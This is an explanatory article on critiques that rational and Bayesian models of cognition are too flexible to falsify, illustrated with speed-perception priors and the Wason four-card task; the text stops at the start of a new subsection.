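# Flexibility and falsifiability critiques of rational models of cognition

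## What rational models of cognition are and what critics object to

A rational model of cognition is a mathematical model that explains what people perceive, believe or choose by treating it as the best solution to some problem. The modeller states the problem, works out the best answer, and compares that answer with what people do. Researchers have built such models of memory, reading, movement planning and financial choices. Many are Bayesian, meaning they use probability theory to describe how a person should revise beliefs given the evidence.

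The approach is meant to narrow the search for mental mechanisms. Lieder and Griffiths point out in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, so experiments alone will not identify the right one. Assuming that the mind does its job well leaves far fewer candidates. Critics answer that the modeller also chooses what the job is, so the narrowing can be an illusion.

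### From evidence to action

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where the upright bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. P(E | H) is the evidence likelihood: how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(E) is the probability of the evidence overall, and the result, P(H | E), is the posterior.

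*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012), a long critique of these models, illustrates the rule with a blood test for lung cancer. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 thirty-year-old men have the disease, and the test is positive for 99.5% of men who have it and 1% of men who do not. Among 1,000 men, about 5 sick men and 10 healthy men will test positive, so a man with a positive result has roughly a one in three chance of having cancer, which most people find surprisingly low. For a ninety-year-old lifelong smoker whose prior probability of cancer is one in three, the same result would mean a probability of 98%.

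A posterior does not yet predict what anyone will do. For that the model needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. The standard assumption is that people take the action with the highest expected utility:

a* = argmax<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>o</sub> u(o) × P(o | a).

For each action a, the model multiplies the utility u of every possible outcome o by its probability under that action, adds up the products, and picks the action with the largest total. For example, suppose a surgeon sees the thirty-year-old's positive test, and operating is worth 10 points more than leaving him alone if he has cancer and 4 points less if he is healthy (the points are invented). At a one in three chance of cancer, operating gains 10 × 1/3 − 4 × 2/3, or about 0.7 points, so the model predicts that the surgeon operates. If operating on a healthy man is worth 6 points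 less instead of 4, the gain becomes a loss of about 0.7, and the model predicts that the surgeon waits.

### Rational analysis

John R. Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced the term "rational analysis" in 1990 for the practice of explaining a mental ability by deriving the best solution to the problem that it supposedly solves. Anderson (2025), in *Rational Analysis*, sets the method out in six steps, in paraphrase:

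1. State exactly which goals the mental system serves.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system has adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about limits on computation.
4. Derive the behaviour that would be best under the first three steps.
5. Check the prediction against the experimental literature.
6. If the prediction is off, go round again.

The steps concern the problem and leave the procedure largely open. That division goes back to David Marr, a vision scientist who argued that one can understand any information-processing system at several levels. For a cash register, the first level is the problem it solves, which is adding prices. Addition is the right operation partly because the order in which goods reach the till should not affect the bill. The second level is the procedure, such as which numerals the machine uses and how it carries digits, and the third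 is the gears or transistors. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, credits Marr, Anderson and the psychologist Roger Shepard with the same strategy of finding the abstract problem behind an ability and using its ideal solution to learn why people do what they do. A match between people's behavior and the ideal solution is weak evidence about the procedure, since a crude shortcut may give nearly the same answers as Bayes' rule.

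Anderson's own model of categories shows how hard it is to keep assumptions about the mind's procedure out of a rational model. He supposed that people group objects in order to predict features they have not yet observed, such as what a new object is called. The ideal prediction averages over every possible way of grouping the objects seen so far, and ten objects can be grouped in 115,975 ways. As Icard (2023) recounts in *Resource Rationality*, Anderson could not compute this optimum. He assumed instead that the mind commits to the single most probable grouping after each new object. That shortcut, brought in under the third step, turned out to be crucial to the model's success, because the order in which people meet objects affects the categories they form, whereas the ideal calculation gives the same answer in any order.

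### Adding the cost of thinking

Resource-rational models bring such limits into the problem itself. People use the best strategy available to them once time, memory and effort count as costs. Lightly simplified, Lieder and Griffiths define the best strategy h* for a brain B as

h* = argmax<sub>h ∈ H<sub>B</sub></sub> { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t<sub>h</sub>, ρ, λ)] }.

H<sub>B</sub> is the set of strategies that this brain can run, and E stands for the expected value, or average. The first term is the expected utility of the judgement or decision that a strategy produces. The second is the strategy's expected cognitive cost, which depends on how long it runs (t<sub>h</sub>), how much mental capacity it uses (ρ), and what a unit of that capacity would be worth per unit of time if the person used it for something else (λ). If careful calculation brings 10 points at a cost of 4 and a rule of thumb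 brings 8 at a cost of 1, the rule of thumb has the higher net value, 7 against 6. If the cost of calculating were halved, calculation would be better, with 8 against 7. A second version of the definition replaces the true environment with the information about it that the person has acquired through experience or inheritance.

Icard describes an example, a study of reading by Richard Lewis and colleagues. People looked along a row of six four-letter strings and reported whether any was not a word. The model left open how much evidence a reader gathers before moving on to the next string and how much before answering. It took the delays in the eye and brain from earlier research. Lewis and colleagues calculated the best values of the two open quantities, rather than fitting them to the data, for each of three payment schemes that rewarded speed and accuracy in different proportions. People's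 behaviour resembled the optimum under all three schemes, and versions of the model without the delays fitted worse.

Lieder and Griffiths turn the definition into a five-step method:

1. Describe the ability as a problem together with its solution.
2. Propose a class of procedures that the mind might use to approximate the solution, along with what they cost and what extra accuracy is worth.
3. Find the procedure in that class that best balances accuracy against cost.
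4. Test the resulting predictions against data.
5. Where they miss badly, revise the problem or the assumed procedures and costs, then repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

The fifth step lets the modeller change the assumptions when the model does not fit the data. Scientists in every field do this, and it is not wrong in itself, but the five steps do not require fresh data to test the revised model. The steps also let an analyst stop and conclude that people fall well short of the optimum, after a reasonable attempt to model their limits. For example, some analyses have concluded that in simple perceptual judgements, people gather more evidence before answering than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy would justify.

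### What a modeller can adjust

Lieder and Griffiths count up to three degrees of freedom in a traditional rational model (the prior, the data and the utility function) and two more in a resource-rational model, the available resources and their costs. The evidence likelihood is worth counting separately, as is the decision rule, which turns expected utilities into choices. A common decision rule makes the probability of an action proportional to e<sup>β × EU</sup>, where EU is the action's expected utility. With a large β, a person almost always takes the best action, and with β near zero, they pick almost at random.

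In the surgeon's case, operating is the better choice whenever the probability of cancer exceeds about 29%. With the original numbers, the probability is 33%, so the model predicts that the surgeon will operate. If the surgeon waits instead, a change to any of the six parts can make the model fit this choice.

| Part | A change that accommodates waiting |
|---|---|
| Prior | The surgeon believes that 2 men in 1,000 have the disease, which puts the posterior at one in six |
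| Evidence likelihood | The surgeon believes that 2% of healthy men test positive, which puts it at one in five |
| Utility function | A needless operation costs 6 points |
| Set of strategies | The surgeon can only follow a habit, such as asking for a second test |
| Cognitive cost | Working out the odds takes more effort than it is worth, so the surgeon falls back on the habit |
| Decision rule | Choices vary around the best one, so the surgeon sometimes waits |

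Bowers and Davis find real adjustments of this kind in the Bayesian Reader, Dennis Norris's model of how people recognise printed words. At first, the prior for each word was based on how often it occurs in the language. The age at which people learn a word also affects how fast they recognise it, and Norris argued that the prior could account for this too. In the model, a temporary change in the prior also explains why flashing a word for a twentieth of a second makes the same word easier to read straight afterwards. The part of the model that codes letters went through several versions, because the first could not explain why a glimpse of "talbe" helps people read "TABLE". Bowers and Davis object to Norris's statement that considering the data had not changed the model in any way, though they do not blame modellers for replacing parts that fail.

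### Why a good fit can be weak evidence

A model with many adjustable parts may fit the data closely and still gain little support from the fit. Roberts and Pashler argued in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000) that a good fit does not show what a reader most needs to know: how flexible the theory is (the range of possible data it could have fitted), how firmly the data rule out what the theory could not fit, and whether any other result was likely in the first place.

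By Bayes' rule, if a model would have fitted the data whether or not its account of the mind was true, the fit leaves the probability of that account unchanged. This applies to the surgeon's model when all six parts are free, because it can fit either a decision to operate or a decision to wait. If researchers fixed five of the parts by separate measurement, a decision to wait might count against the model.

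Roberts and Pashler also claimed that no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, including Kepler's work. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler accepted Kepler's work as good practice because anyone could see which observations would have contradicted it. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, similarly holds that a fit is persuasive when the theory could plausibly have failed the test. Such a theory is falsifiable in a useful sense because it rules out observations that might well have occurred.

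### Two charges

Critics object that rational models are so flexible that modellers can present almost any behaviour as optimal. Bowers and Davis argue that modellers alter priors, evidence likelihoods and utility functions after seeing the results, and that different results would have prompted a different Bayesian theory with the same conclusion. *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, 2012) replied that this misdescribes the purpose of Bayesian models. Yet the two sides disagree less on the central point than the tone of the exchange suggests. Icard, who favours the resource-rational approach, grants that any behaviour is optimal under some analysis. Lieder and Griffiths call optimality a device for generating hypotheses and say that no success of the method could prove that people are resource-rational.

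The charge therefore holds against the framework, the general way of building models, but whether it holds against a specific model depends on where that model's assumptions came from. Anderson concedes that most models of the environment in rational analysis lack hard evidence that they describe the world people live in. His model of memory is a partial exception. Anderson and Lael Schooler treated each word in a *New York Times* headline as a demand on the reader's memory, and found that the pattern of these demands over time resembled the one the model had assumed. Cognitive limits are harder to establish this way. Lieder and Griffiths require modellers to ground the assumed limits in evidence or to test them, but agree with critics that the field still needs a principled method for identifying those limits.

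The charge of regress applies to resource-rational models in particular. Weighing the benefits of each strategy against the time and effort it requires also takes time and effort. A person who ought to take that effort into account must first decide how much of it to use, which calls for a further decision, and so on without end. Formal accounts of the regress examine whether such a series can stop. Reasoning about which reasoning to do, and when to stop, is called metareasoning, and Lieder and Griffiths say that doing it perfectly is even less feasible than deciding perfectly. They answer that nobody has to solve their equation on the spot, because evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly found good strategies already. This answer makes the first charge harder to meet, since the modeller may now also choose the environment in which a strategy proved useful. Lieder and Griffiths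 suggest, for example, that human memory may suit the conditions in which it evolved better than modern life, where people need to remember ten-digit numbers.

### Inferring wants from choices

Both charges bear on value learning, in which a machine infers what people want from their behaviour or statements. Here Bayes' rule runs over candidate utility functions, and a person's choices serve as the evidence:

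P(u | choices) ∝ P(choices | u) × P(u).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to"; the overall probability of the choices is omitted because it is the same for every candidate. P(u) is a prior over utility functions. P(choices | u) is the choice likelihood, the probability of the observed choices under a model of the person with utility function u. To calculate it, the machine needs an account of what the person believes, which strategies the person can use, how much effort thinking takes, and how these factors produce a choice. These are all the rows of the surgeon's table except the utility function. Suppose the machine observes the surgeon waiting and considers two candidate utility functions, one in which a needless operation loses 4 points and one in which it loses 6. It assumes that the surgeon always takes the best action. If it also assumes that the surgeon's prior is 5 in 1,000, waiting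 is best only under the second candidate, so the machine concludes that the loss is 6 points. If it instead assumes a prior of 2 in 1,000, waiting is best under both candidates, and the machine learns nothing about what the surgeon wants.

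## Speed perception: changing the assumed prior after contrary data

A drifting pattern of stripes, called a grating, usually looks slower when its stripes are faint than when they are bold, even if the speed is the same. *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) explained this as the best guess a visual system could make from unreliable measurements, given a prior that favours slow movement. Later experiments found gratings that look faster when they are faint, and Simoncelli and a new co-author remarked that a different prior could fit such a result.

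### How a slow-speed prior works

The model rests on two assumptions: measurements of movement in the image are noisy, and slow speeds are more probable than fast ones. Both the noise and the prior follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The prior's curve is centred on zero, so the most probable speed, before any evidence, is no movement at all. For movement along a single line, Bayes' rule then gives

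perceived speed = w × measured speed, with w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance).

Variance measures how widely a bell curve spreads. The smaller the weight w on the evidence, the further the prior pulls the estimate towards zero.

Suppose the prior variance is 4 and the noise variance is 1. The weight w is then 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and a grating that moves at 5 degrees of visual angle per second appears on average to move at 4. At lower contrast, the brightness at each point changes less as the grating passes, so the same noise hides more of the movement. In the model, halving the contrast quadruples the noise variance. This reduces w to 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, and the grating appears on average to move at 2.5 degrees per second.

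The same two assumptions explain some errors about direction. When an edge moves behind a small window, only the part of its movement at right angles to the edge is visible, so many speeds and directions are possible. A thin rhombus has nearly parallel edges, which leave a wide range of movements open when it slides sideways, and the slower ones are diagonal. A faint thin rhombus does appear to move diagonally, whereas a bold thin one or a fat one appears to move sideways. Earlier theories applied one rule to some of these shapes and a second rule to the others. Weiss and colleagues objected that "with a complicated enough combination scheme one can model any experiment". Critics now make a similar objection to Bayesian models.

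Weiss and colleagues compared their model with six published sets of results. For each experiment, they adjusted one number by hand, the ratio of the noise to the spread of the prior, and kept it fixed across conditions. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the prior or the form of the noise. They argued that these simple assumptions accounted for much of the data, at least qualitatively, and that researchers could later estimate the prior from the movement people encounter.

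### Different assumptions, same predictions

Average errors in perceived speed are not enough to determine how strongly a person expects slow movement. If the prior variance is 8 and the noise variance is 2, the measurement gets a weight of 0.8. At half the contrast, the noise variance rises to 8 and the weight falls to 0.5. Halving all three variances leaves both weights unchanged. A person with a firm expectation and good measurements therefore makes the same average errors as a person with a looser expectation and worse measurements, and collecting more of these errors would not identify either variance.

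Even with this freedom, the model cannot fit every result. The weight is below 1 for any pair of variances, and more noise always lowers it, so a faint grating can never look faster than a bold one moving at the same speed. Weiss and colleagues also found that no value of their adjustable number would make the model predict that people judge thin rhombuses more accurately than fat ones. Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, distinguishes vague theories, whose predictions are unclear, from flexible ones, whose predictions depend on their parameters but are specific once those are set. By that standard the 2002 model is not vague, and with one adjustable number it is not very flexible. The modeller has more freedom in choosing the shape of the prior. The 2002 model uses a bell curve, but a modeller who has no evidence for one shape can easily switch to another.

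### Faint gratings that look faster

Evidence against the model was published before the model itself. In 1982 the psychologist Peter Thompson reported that lowering a grating's contrast made it look faster, not slower, once more than about eight pairs of stripes passed a given point each second (8 hertz). Ten years later Leland Stone and Thompson could not reproduce this with a stricter method, in which people had to choose the faster of two gratings, and they suspected the first result was an artefact. Weiss and colleagues cited these doubts when they set Thompson's finding aside, which was reasonable at the time. But Thompson, Brooks and Hammett (2005) confirmed in *Speed can go up as well as down at low contrast* that fast gratings can look faster than they are when contrast is low.

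*Perceptual distortions of speed at low luminance* (Hammett, Champion, Thompson et al., 2006) tested whether the Bayesian account could predict a new result as well as describe a known one, by dimming the patterns instead of fading them. Dimming barely changed the apparent speed of patterns slower than 4 degrees per second, but it made faster patterns look too fast. If dim light makes measurements noisier, a slow-speed prior should have made the faster patterns look slower.

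Both groups preferred a ratio model, in which apparent speed depends on how strongly a mechanism tuned to fast movement responds compared with one tuned to slow movement. Fading a slow pattern weakens the fast-tuned response proportionately more, so the ratio drops and the pattern looks slower. A fast pattern looks faster when faded because the slow-tuned response weakens proportionately more, which raises the ratio.

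Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, found no reversal in any of their five subjects at speeds of up to 12 degrees per second, although the usual effect shrank at high speeds and vanished for some subjects. They added that their model could have fitted a reversal if given a prior that rises again at high speeds. This is mathematically correct, because noise pulls an estimate towards whichever nearby speeds are more probable, and where the prior rises with speed, those are the higher ones. But such a prior means that people expect very fast movement more than moderately fast movement, and Stocker and Simoncelli gave no independent reason to believe this.

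A prior of that kind might still not be enough. *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception* (Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès, 2014) reports that the speed at which Thompson's group found the reversal depended on the width of the stripes. The reversal came at 3 to 4 degrees per second with two pairs of stripes per degree, and at 1.25 to 1.75 with eight pairs. At 2.5 degrees per second, lowering the contrast should therefore make the wide stripes look slower and the narrow stripes look faster. A single prior over speeds cannot both fall and rise at 2.5, so the modeller would need a separate prior for each stripe width.

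### Measuring the noise separately

Stocker and Simoncelli also separated the prior from the noise by using how much a person's answers vary when the same pair of gratings is shown repeatedly. For example, if a person compares gratings moving at 5 and 6 degrees per second, both sets of variances that give a weight of 0.8 make the gratings appear to move at 4 and 4.8 on average. But the person would pick the faster grating about 76% of the time with a noise variance of 1, and only about 69% of the time with a noise variance of 2.

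In the experiment, subjects chose the faster of two gratings that appeared side by side for one second. They saw 72 combinations of speed and contrast, 80 times each. Stocker and Simoncelli's calculation uses two approximations:

average error in perceived speed ≈ a(v) × σ²

variance of perceived speed ≈ σ².

Here σ² is the noise variance at a given speed and contrast, and a(v) is the slope of the logarithm of the prior at speed v, which is negative wherever slower speeds are more probable. The variability of the answers gives σ². Dividing the average error by σ² gives the slope, and joining the slopes at different speeds gives the whole prior without assuming it is a bell curve.

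In all five subjects, the recovered priors peaked at the lowest speed tested and declined from there, which supports the 2002 model's basic idea that people expect slow speeds. But the priors gave fast speeds far more probability than a bell curve would. For some subjects, the 2002 model did little better than random guessing. The new model had 18 adjustable parameters and fitted the data almost as well as 72 separate curves with a total of 144 parameters.

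This makes the prior harder to adjust at will, because the errors and the variability must now agree. But the prior is still inferred from the judgements it explains. Stocker and Simoncelli said a further test was needed, to see whether priors recovered from one task predict the same people's behaviour in another. They also warned that the prior and the noise may vary with viewing conditions, such as the part of the retina that receives the image. That may well be true, but it would let a modeller easily explain away a failed prediction in the second task.

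The calculation also assumes that noisy speed measurements are correct on average at every contrast. If lowering a grating's contrast also lowers the average speed measurement, the method wrongly attributes that error to the prior. In *Perceived speed at low luminance*, Freeman and Powell (2022) raise this doubt about attempts to recover priors from behaviour.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory task

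One independent check is to measure how fast things move in ordinary scenes. Freeman and Powell cite an analysis of films and videos by Dawei Dong and Joseph Atick as support for a slow-speed prior. But the model depends on movement across the retina, which Stocker and Simoncelli point out is hard to work out because people move their eyes, heads and bodies.

Another approach, efficient coding, limits the modeller's freedom by making the choice of prior constrain how noise varies with speed. It assumes that the brain devotes more of its limited capacity to common speeds and so measures them more precisely. Efficient coding also makes some likelihoods lopsided, which can push an estimate away from the speeds that are most probable under the prior. An error in that direction would refute the simple slow-speed model, but an efficient-coding model may be able to account for it.

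In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) question where the prior comes from. They trained an artificial neural network on natural images to estimate speed and direction, then used it to study why people misjudge the motion of faint objects. They traced the error to a relationship between contrast and speed in natural images rather than to how often different speeds occur. Their explanation still relies on knowledge of the world and could be put in Bayesian terms, but that knowledge differs from what Weiss and colleagues assumed. If they are right, a prior over speeds can fit people's errors well and still misdescribe what people have learned.

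Sotiropoulos and colleagues tried to change the prior directly. Over five days, they showed people fast gratings four times as often as slow ones, but found no consistent change in how fast the gratings looked.

### Whether low contrast adds noise

More recent experiments have tested the other half of the explanation, that faint patterns look slower because they are noisier. Hassan and Hammett, in *Perceptual biases are inconsistent with Bayesian encoding of speed in the human visual system* (2015), found that faint gratings looked slower at low speeds and faster at 16 hertz. Yet people were about equally good at telling speeds apart whether both gratings were faint or both were bold. If faint gratings are no noisier than bold ones, the prior should not have a larger effect on their perceived speed. However, the study had only five subjects and could easily have missed a modest difference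 in noise. Freeman and Powell also cite several studies in which lower contrast did make speeds harder to tell apart.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues found no clear reversal, but they found a pattern that a single prior could not produce. When both gratings had fairly low contrast, the difference in apparent speed shrank as the gratings moved faster. When both had higher contrast, the difference grew. The researchers rejected giving each level of contrast its own prior because nothing justified it apart from the fit. Instead, they passed the measurements through a version of the ratio model before applying Bayes' rule, which raised the share of variation explained from 78% to 85%. The ratio model alone could not fit their results with any settings. Hassan and Hammett object that the combined model's settings are no longer physiologically plausible. This matters because physiological plausibility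 was one of the ratio model's main attractions.

Freeman and Powell returned to dim patterns. In their first experiment, people judged a dim and a bright grating to be equally fast when the dim one moved 15 to 20% more slowly. People were also better at telling speeds apart in the dark, which seemed to fit the Bayesian account, because the prior should slow dim patterns less if they are less noisy. But the apparent contrast of dim gratings changed with their speed, which gave people an extra clue. Once Freeman and Powell removed this clue, people were about equally precise in bright and dim light, and the dim gratings still looked faster by the same amount. In a final experiment, they made the brightness of the bright grating vary at random. People judged its speed less precisely, and it looked slower, as a slow-speed prior predicts. Freeman and Powell conclude that the visual system does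 combine evidence with a prior, but that the evidence is already distorted before they are combined.

The newest test, *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?* (Yu, Kemp and Domini, May 2026), paired a faint grating with a bold one, held the speed of one fixed and varied the other. If contrast affects only the noise, it should not matter which grating varies, because the pair contains the same total noise either way. But people needed a larger change in speed to tell the speeds apart when the faint grating varied. Yu and colleagues suggest that apparent speed rises less steeply with real speed when contrast is low. But a slow-speed prior can have the same effect. In the example with variances of 4 and 1, each extra degree per second adds 0.8 to the apparent speed of the bold grating but only 0.5 to that of the faint one. The result therefore counts against a model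 in which contrast changes only the noise, but it may not count against the 2002 model.

### Models and frameworks: the 2012 exchange

Bowers and Davis had such revisions in mind when they called Bayesian theories "just so" stories, after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. *Psychological Bulletin* published their article in 2012, along with a reply and a rejoinder. In the reply, Griffiths and colleagues distinguished models, which make specific assumptions about a specific phenomenon and can be refuted by experiments, from frameworks, which supply the tools for building models and can't be directly refuted by any experiment. They classed the Bayesian approach as a framework, along with the germ theory of disease and the theory of evolution.

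On this view, a framework survives if it is productive, meaning that its models make new predictions that experiments confirm or open up new lines of research, rather than needing constant patching and yielding little that is new. Griffiths and colleagues also denied that Bayesian models have more freedom than their rivals, since someone building a neural network model also chooses its architecture, learning rule and training examples. They suggested that a Bayesian model's assumptions may attract more criticism because the modeller has to state them openly.

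In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis replied that they had never said Bayesian models were more flexible than others, and had stressed their flexibility because Bayesians often present them as more constrained. They accepted productivity as the right test, but said it requires comparing Bayesian models with serious non-Bayesian rivals, which they thought rarely happens. They also repeated their criticism that modellers change the assumptions and keep the conclusion.

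One of the critics' examples was the speed model. Weiss and colleagues had added a "gain control" function to improve its fit, which converts the physical contrast of a pattern into the contrast a person perceives. The criticism is partly fair, since Weiss and colleagues used a computer search to find a function that made the model fit better. But they also reported that another group had measured each person's function in a separate contrast experiment and then put it into the model. The predictions broadly agreed with that group's data. A function measured this way gives the modeller no extra freedom to fit the speed judgements.

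### Has the slow-speed prior been productive?

Weiss and colleagues explained six sets of results that were already published, so these count for less than successful predictions would. Still, their model used a single adjustable parameter to explain effects that had previously needed several rules. It also led to a testable prediction that people should see movement as slower when they are less able to tell speeds apart. Freeman and Powell cite support for this in hearing, touch and the sense of one's own eye movements, and their experiment with random brightness further confirms it. The approach also produced Stocker and Simoncelli's method of recovering priors.

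The Bayesian model's record on fast and dim patterns is much worse. The slow-speed prior did not predict either reversal, and the proposal of a prior that rises at high speeds is a patch in the sense that Griffiths and colleagues describe, because it came after the contrary data and predicted nothing else. The ratio model does better on these patterns. Hammett and colleagues extended it to dim patterns using known changes in how nerve cells respond, and Hassan and Hammett used it to predict, correctly, that the reversal would occur at lower speeds in dim light. But the ratio model does not fit the results of Sotiropoulos and colleagues, so it cannot simply replace the Bayesian one. Combining the two explains more of the data but requires giving up the original claim that these illusions come from optimal inference alone.

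Weiss and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2002. If the adjustable number in their model differs between people but stays the same for each person, those who most underestimate the speed of faint gratings should also make the largest errors about the direction of certain crossed gratings. A researcher could fit the number to a person's speed judgements, then predict that person's direction judgements without adjusting anything else.

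## The four-card task and penalty kicks: changing the assumed problem or goal

The speed models all assume that the visual system's task is to estimate how fast something moves, so the argument is mostly about the prior. With reasoning and choice, it is less clear what people are trying to do. Peter Wason's four-card task and a study of goalkeepers facing penalty kicks both seemed to show people making obvious mistakes. Other researchers then argued that the same behaviour was close to optimal, assuming people were solving a different problem or had a different goal.

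### Wason's four cards

Wason, a psychologist, introduced the four-card task in 1966. An experimenter lays out four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. People must say which cards they would turn over to find out whether the rule is true. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it. Only the A and the 7 could have this pairing, so logically people should turn over those two.

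*A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) cites results in which only 4% of people did so. The most common choice was the A and the 2 (46%), followed by the A alone (33%). Choosing the 2 looks like a mistake, because nothing on its other side could break the rule.

Oaksford and Chater argued that people are solving a different problem. On their account, people turn the cards that should best help them decide between two hypotheses: that the rule holds, and that letters and numbers are unrelated. This treats the four cards as a sample from a larger pack, so a vowel behind the 2 is evidence that the rule holds for the pack. If the rule covered only the four cards, turning the 2 would be useless.

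The model measures uncertainty in bits:

uncertainty = −Σ<sub>i</sub> P(H<sub>i</sub>) × log<sub>2</sub> P(H<sub>i</sub>).

With two hypotheses, uncertainty is 1 bit when they are equally probable and zero when one is certain. The expected information gain from turning a card is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty afterward, with each possible hidden side weighted by its probability.

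### What each card is worth

Suppose vowels and even numbers are both rare. In a pack of 100 cards, 10 have a vowel, and 10% of the other 90 (9 cards) have an even number. If the rule holds, all 10 vowel cards have even numbers, so 10 of the 19 even cards (53%) have a vowel. If letters and numbers are unrelated, only 1 of the 10 vowel cards has an even number, so 1 of the 10 even cards (10%) has a vowel.

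Someone who starts out undecided has a 31% chance of finding a vowel behind the 2. That would raise the probability of the rule to 84% and leave 0.63 bits of uncertainty. A consonant would lower the probability to 34% and leave 0.93 bits. The expected gain is therefore

1 − (0.31 × 0.63 + 0.69 × 0.93) ≈ 0.16 bits.

A vowel behind the 7 would refute the rule, but the chance of finding one is only 5%, and a consonant would barely change the probability that the rule is true. Turning over the 7 therefore provides about 0.05 bits of information on average.

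Now suppose the pack resembles ordinary letters and numbers, with vowels on a fifth of the cards and even numbers on half of the rest. A third of the even cards have a vowel if the rule holds, compared with a fifth if it does not. These proportions are so close that turning over the 2 gives almost no evidence about the rule. The chance of finding a vowel behind the 7, meanwhile, doubles to 10%.

| Card | Expected gain if both properties are rare | Expected gain with ordinary letters and numbers |
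|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 bits | 0.31 bits |
| 2 | 0.16 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 7 | 0.05 bits | 0.11 bits |
| K | 0 | 0 |

If both properties are rare, ranking the cards by value gives the same order as ranking them by popularity. With ordinary letters and numbers, the two most valuable cards are the logically correct ones. The model can therefore explain the choice of the 2 only by assuming that people treat even numbers as rare, although half of all numbers are even.

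### Where the rarity assumption came from

Oaksford and Chater defend rarity by arguing that everyday words such as "table", "car" and "gorilla" apply to very few things, so most rules that people test in ordinary life concern rare properties. In *Optimal data selection*, a later review of the debate, they add that experimenters rarely say what pack the cards come from, so people rely on their everyday expectations. This is plausible for a rule such as "if there is an A, there is a 2", where both properties are uncommon, but less plausible for a rule about vowels and even numbers.

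The philosophers Crupi and Calzavarini (2023), in *Critique of pure Bayesian cognitive science*, object that people's choices in the task helped determine the assumption that was then used to explain those choices. They accept using rational analysis to build a model this way, but they criticize some Bayesians for then treating the fit as strong support. They also object when these Bayesians favor their model over rivals that fit equally well because it makes people rational, since how people ought to reason is not evidence of how they do.

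This is a fair description of the 1994 argument, although Oaksford and Chater were open about much of it. They wrote that a good fit shows only that the analysis is a useful way to organise the data. They said the rationality of people's choices depends on whether the model describes the environment correctly.

Crupi and Calzavarini contrast this with a Bayesian account of a different error. Many people who read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The account holds that people are swayed by how strongly the description supports each statement. It predicted that fewer people would make the error with "a bank teller who owns black shoes", even if they think Linda more likely to own black shoes than to be a feminist. Experiments confirmed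 this prediction. The account does not depend on the error being rational.

### Later changes to the model

The psychologists Evans and Over objected that the 1994 model was wrong as a standard of good reasoning and could not fit two published sets of results. Another psychologist, Laming, argued that a correct Bayesian analysis gives the same answer as logic. In their reply, *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater offered an equivalent measure of information, modified the model to deal with the results, and rejected Laming's analysis.

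The version in *Optimal data selection* allows the rule to have exceptions and assumes that even numbers are equally common under both hypotheses. It also uses a formula by the psychologist Hattori to convert a card's information gain into the probability that someone will turn it. Oaksford and Chater fitted this version to 34 experiments with 845 people. For each experiment they adjusted two probabilities, one for the property in each half of the rule, to match how often people chose each of the four cards. The model fitted acceptably in 33 of the 34.

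The fitted probabilities averaged 22% and 27%. Anderson had earlier arrived at 25% for causes and 27% for effects when he modelled experiments in which people judged what caused what. The similarity gives rarity some independent support, but not much, because Anderson's figures also came from fitting a rational model to people's judgements.

Oaksford and Chater also fitted a model of two rival theories, which hold that people reason logically but often incompletely. It too had two adjustable numbers per experiment and failed in only one of the 34, though its overall fit was somewhat worse. The rival theories imply that everyone should turn the A, but 89% of people did, so Oaksford and Chater had to allow for error on that card before the model could fit at all well.

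### Why people do not turn every card

In *How do individuals reason in the Wason card selection task?*, Wagenmakers (2009) questions how the model describes individual choices. One problem is that people can turn cards without penalty, so anyone who wants information should turn every card that offers any. In the 1994 model, those cards are the A, the 2 and the 7, but only 7% of people chose that combination. In the revised model, even the K is slightly informative, so people should turn all four.

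Oaksford and Chater's revised model avoids this result by dividing each card's information gain by the total for all four cards before applying Hattori's formula. If the four cards were equally informative, each would have a 47% chance of being turned, however much it might reveal. Oaksford and Chater point out that their model therefore cannot fit an experiment in which everyone turns all four cards, whereas the rival model fits that result perfectly. This restriction makes their model falsifiable, but it comes from dividing by the total, which does not follow from the aim of gaining information, and from a formula that Hattori had fitted to earlier results on the same task.

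A limit on attention or effort might explain why cards compete. An experimenter could test this by charging people for each card they turn, or by paying them for correct verdicts on the rule, and seeing whether they turn fewer or more cards. Until someone measures the limit, modellers have one more thing they can adjust.

Oaksford and Chater gave a looser defence of a related model, which describes the conclusions people draw from "if" statements. Schroyens and Schaeken had criticised the model using a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. Oaksford and Chater (2003), in *Computational levels and conditional inference*, replied that this evidence did not falsify the model because it might bear on more than one level of explanation. For example, a mismatch might come from the mental procedure rather than from the problem the model describes. This may be correct, but modellers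 can use the same reply to excuse any mismatch unless they say beforehand which results belong to which level.

### Making the properties common

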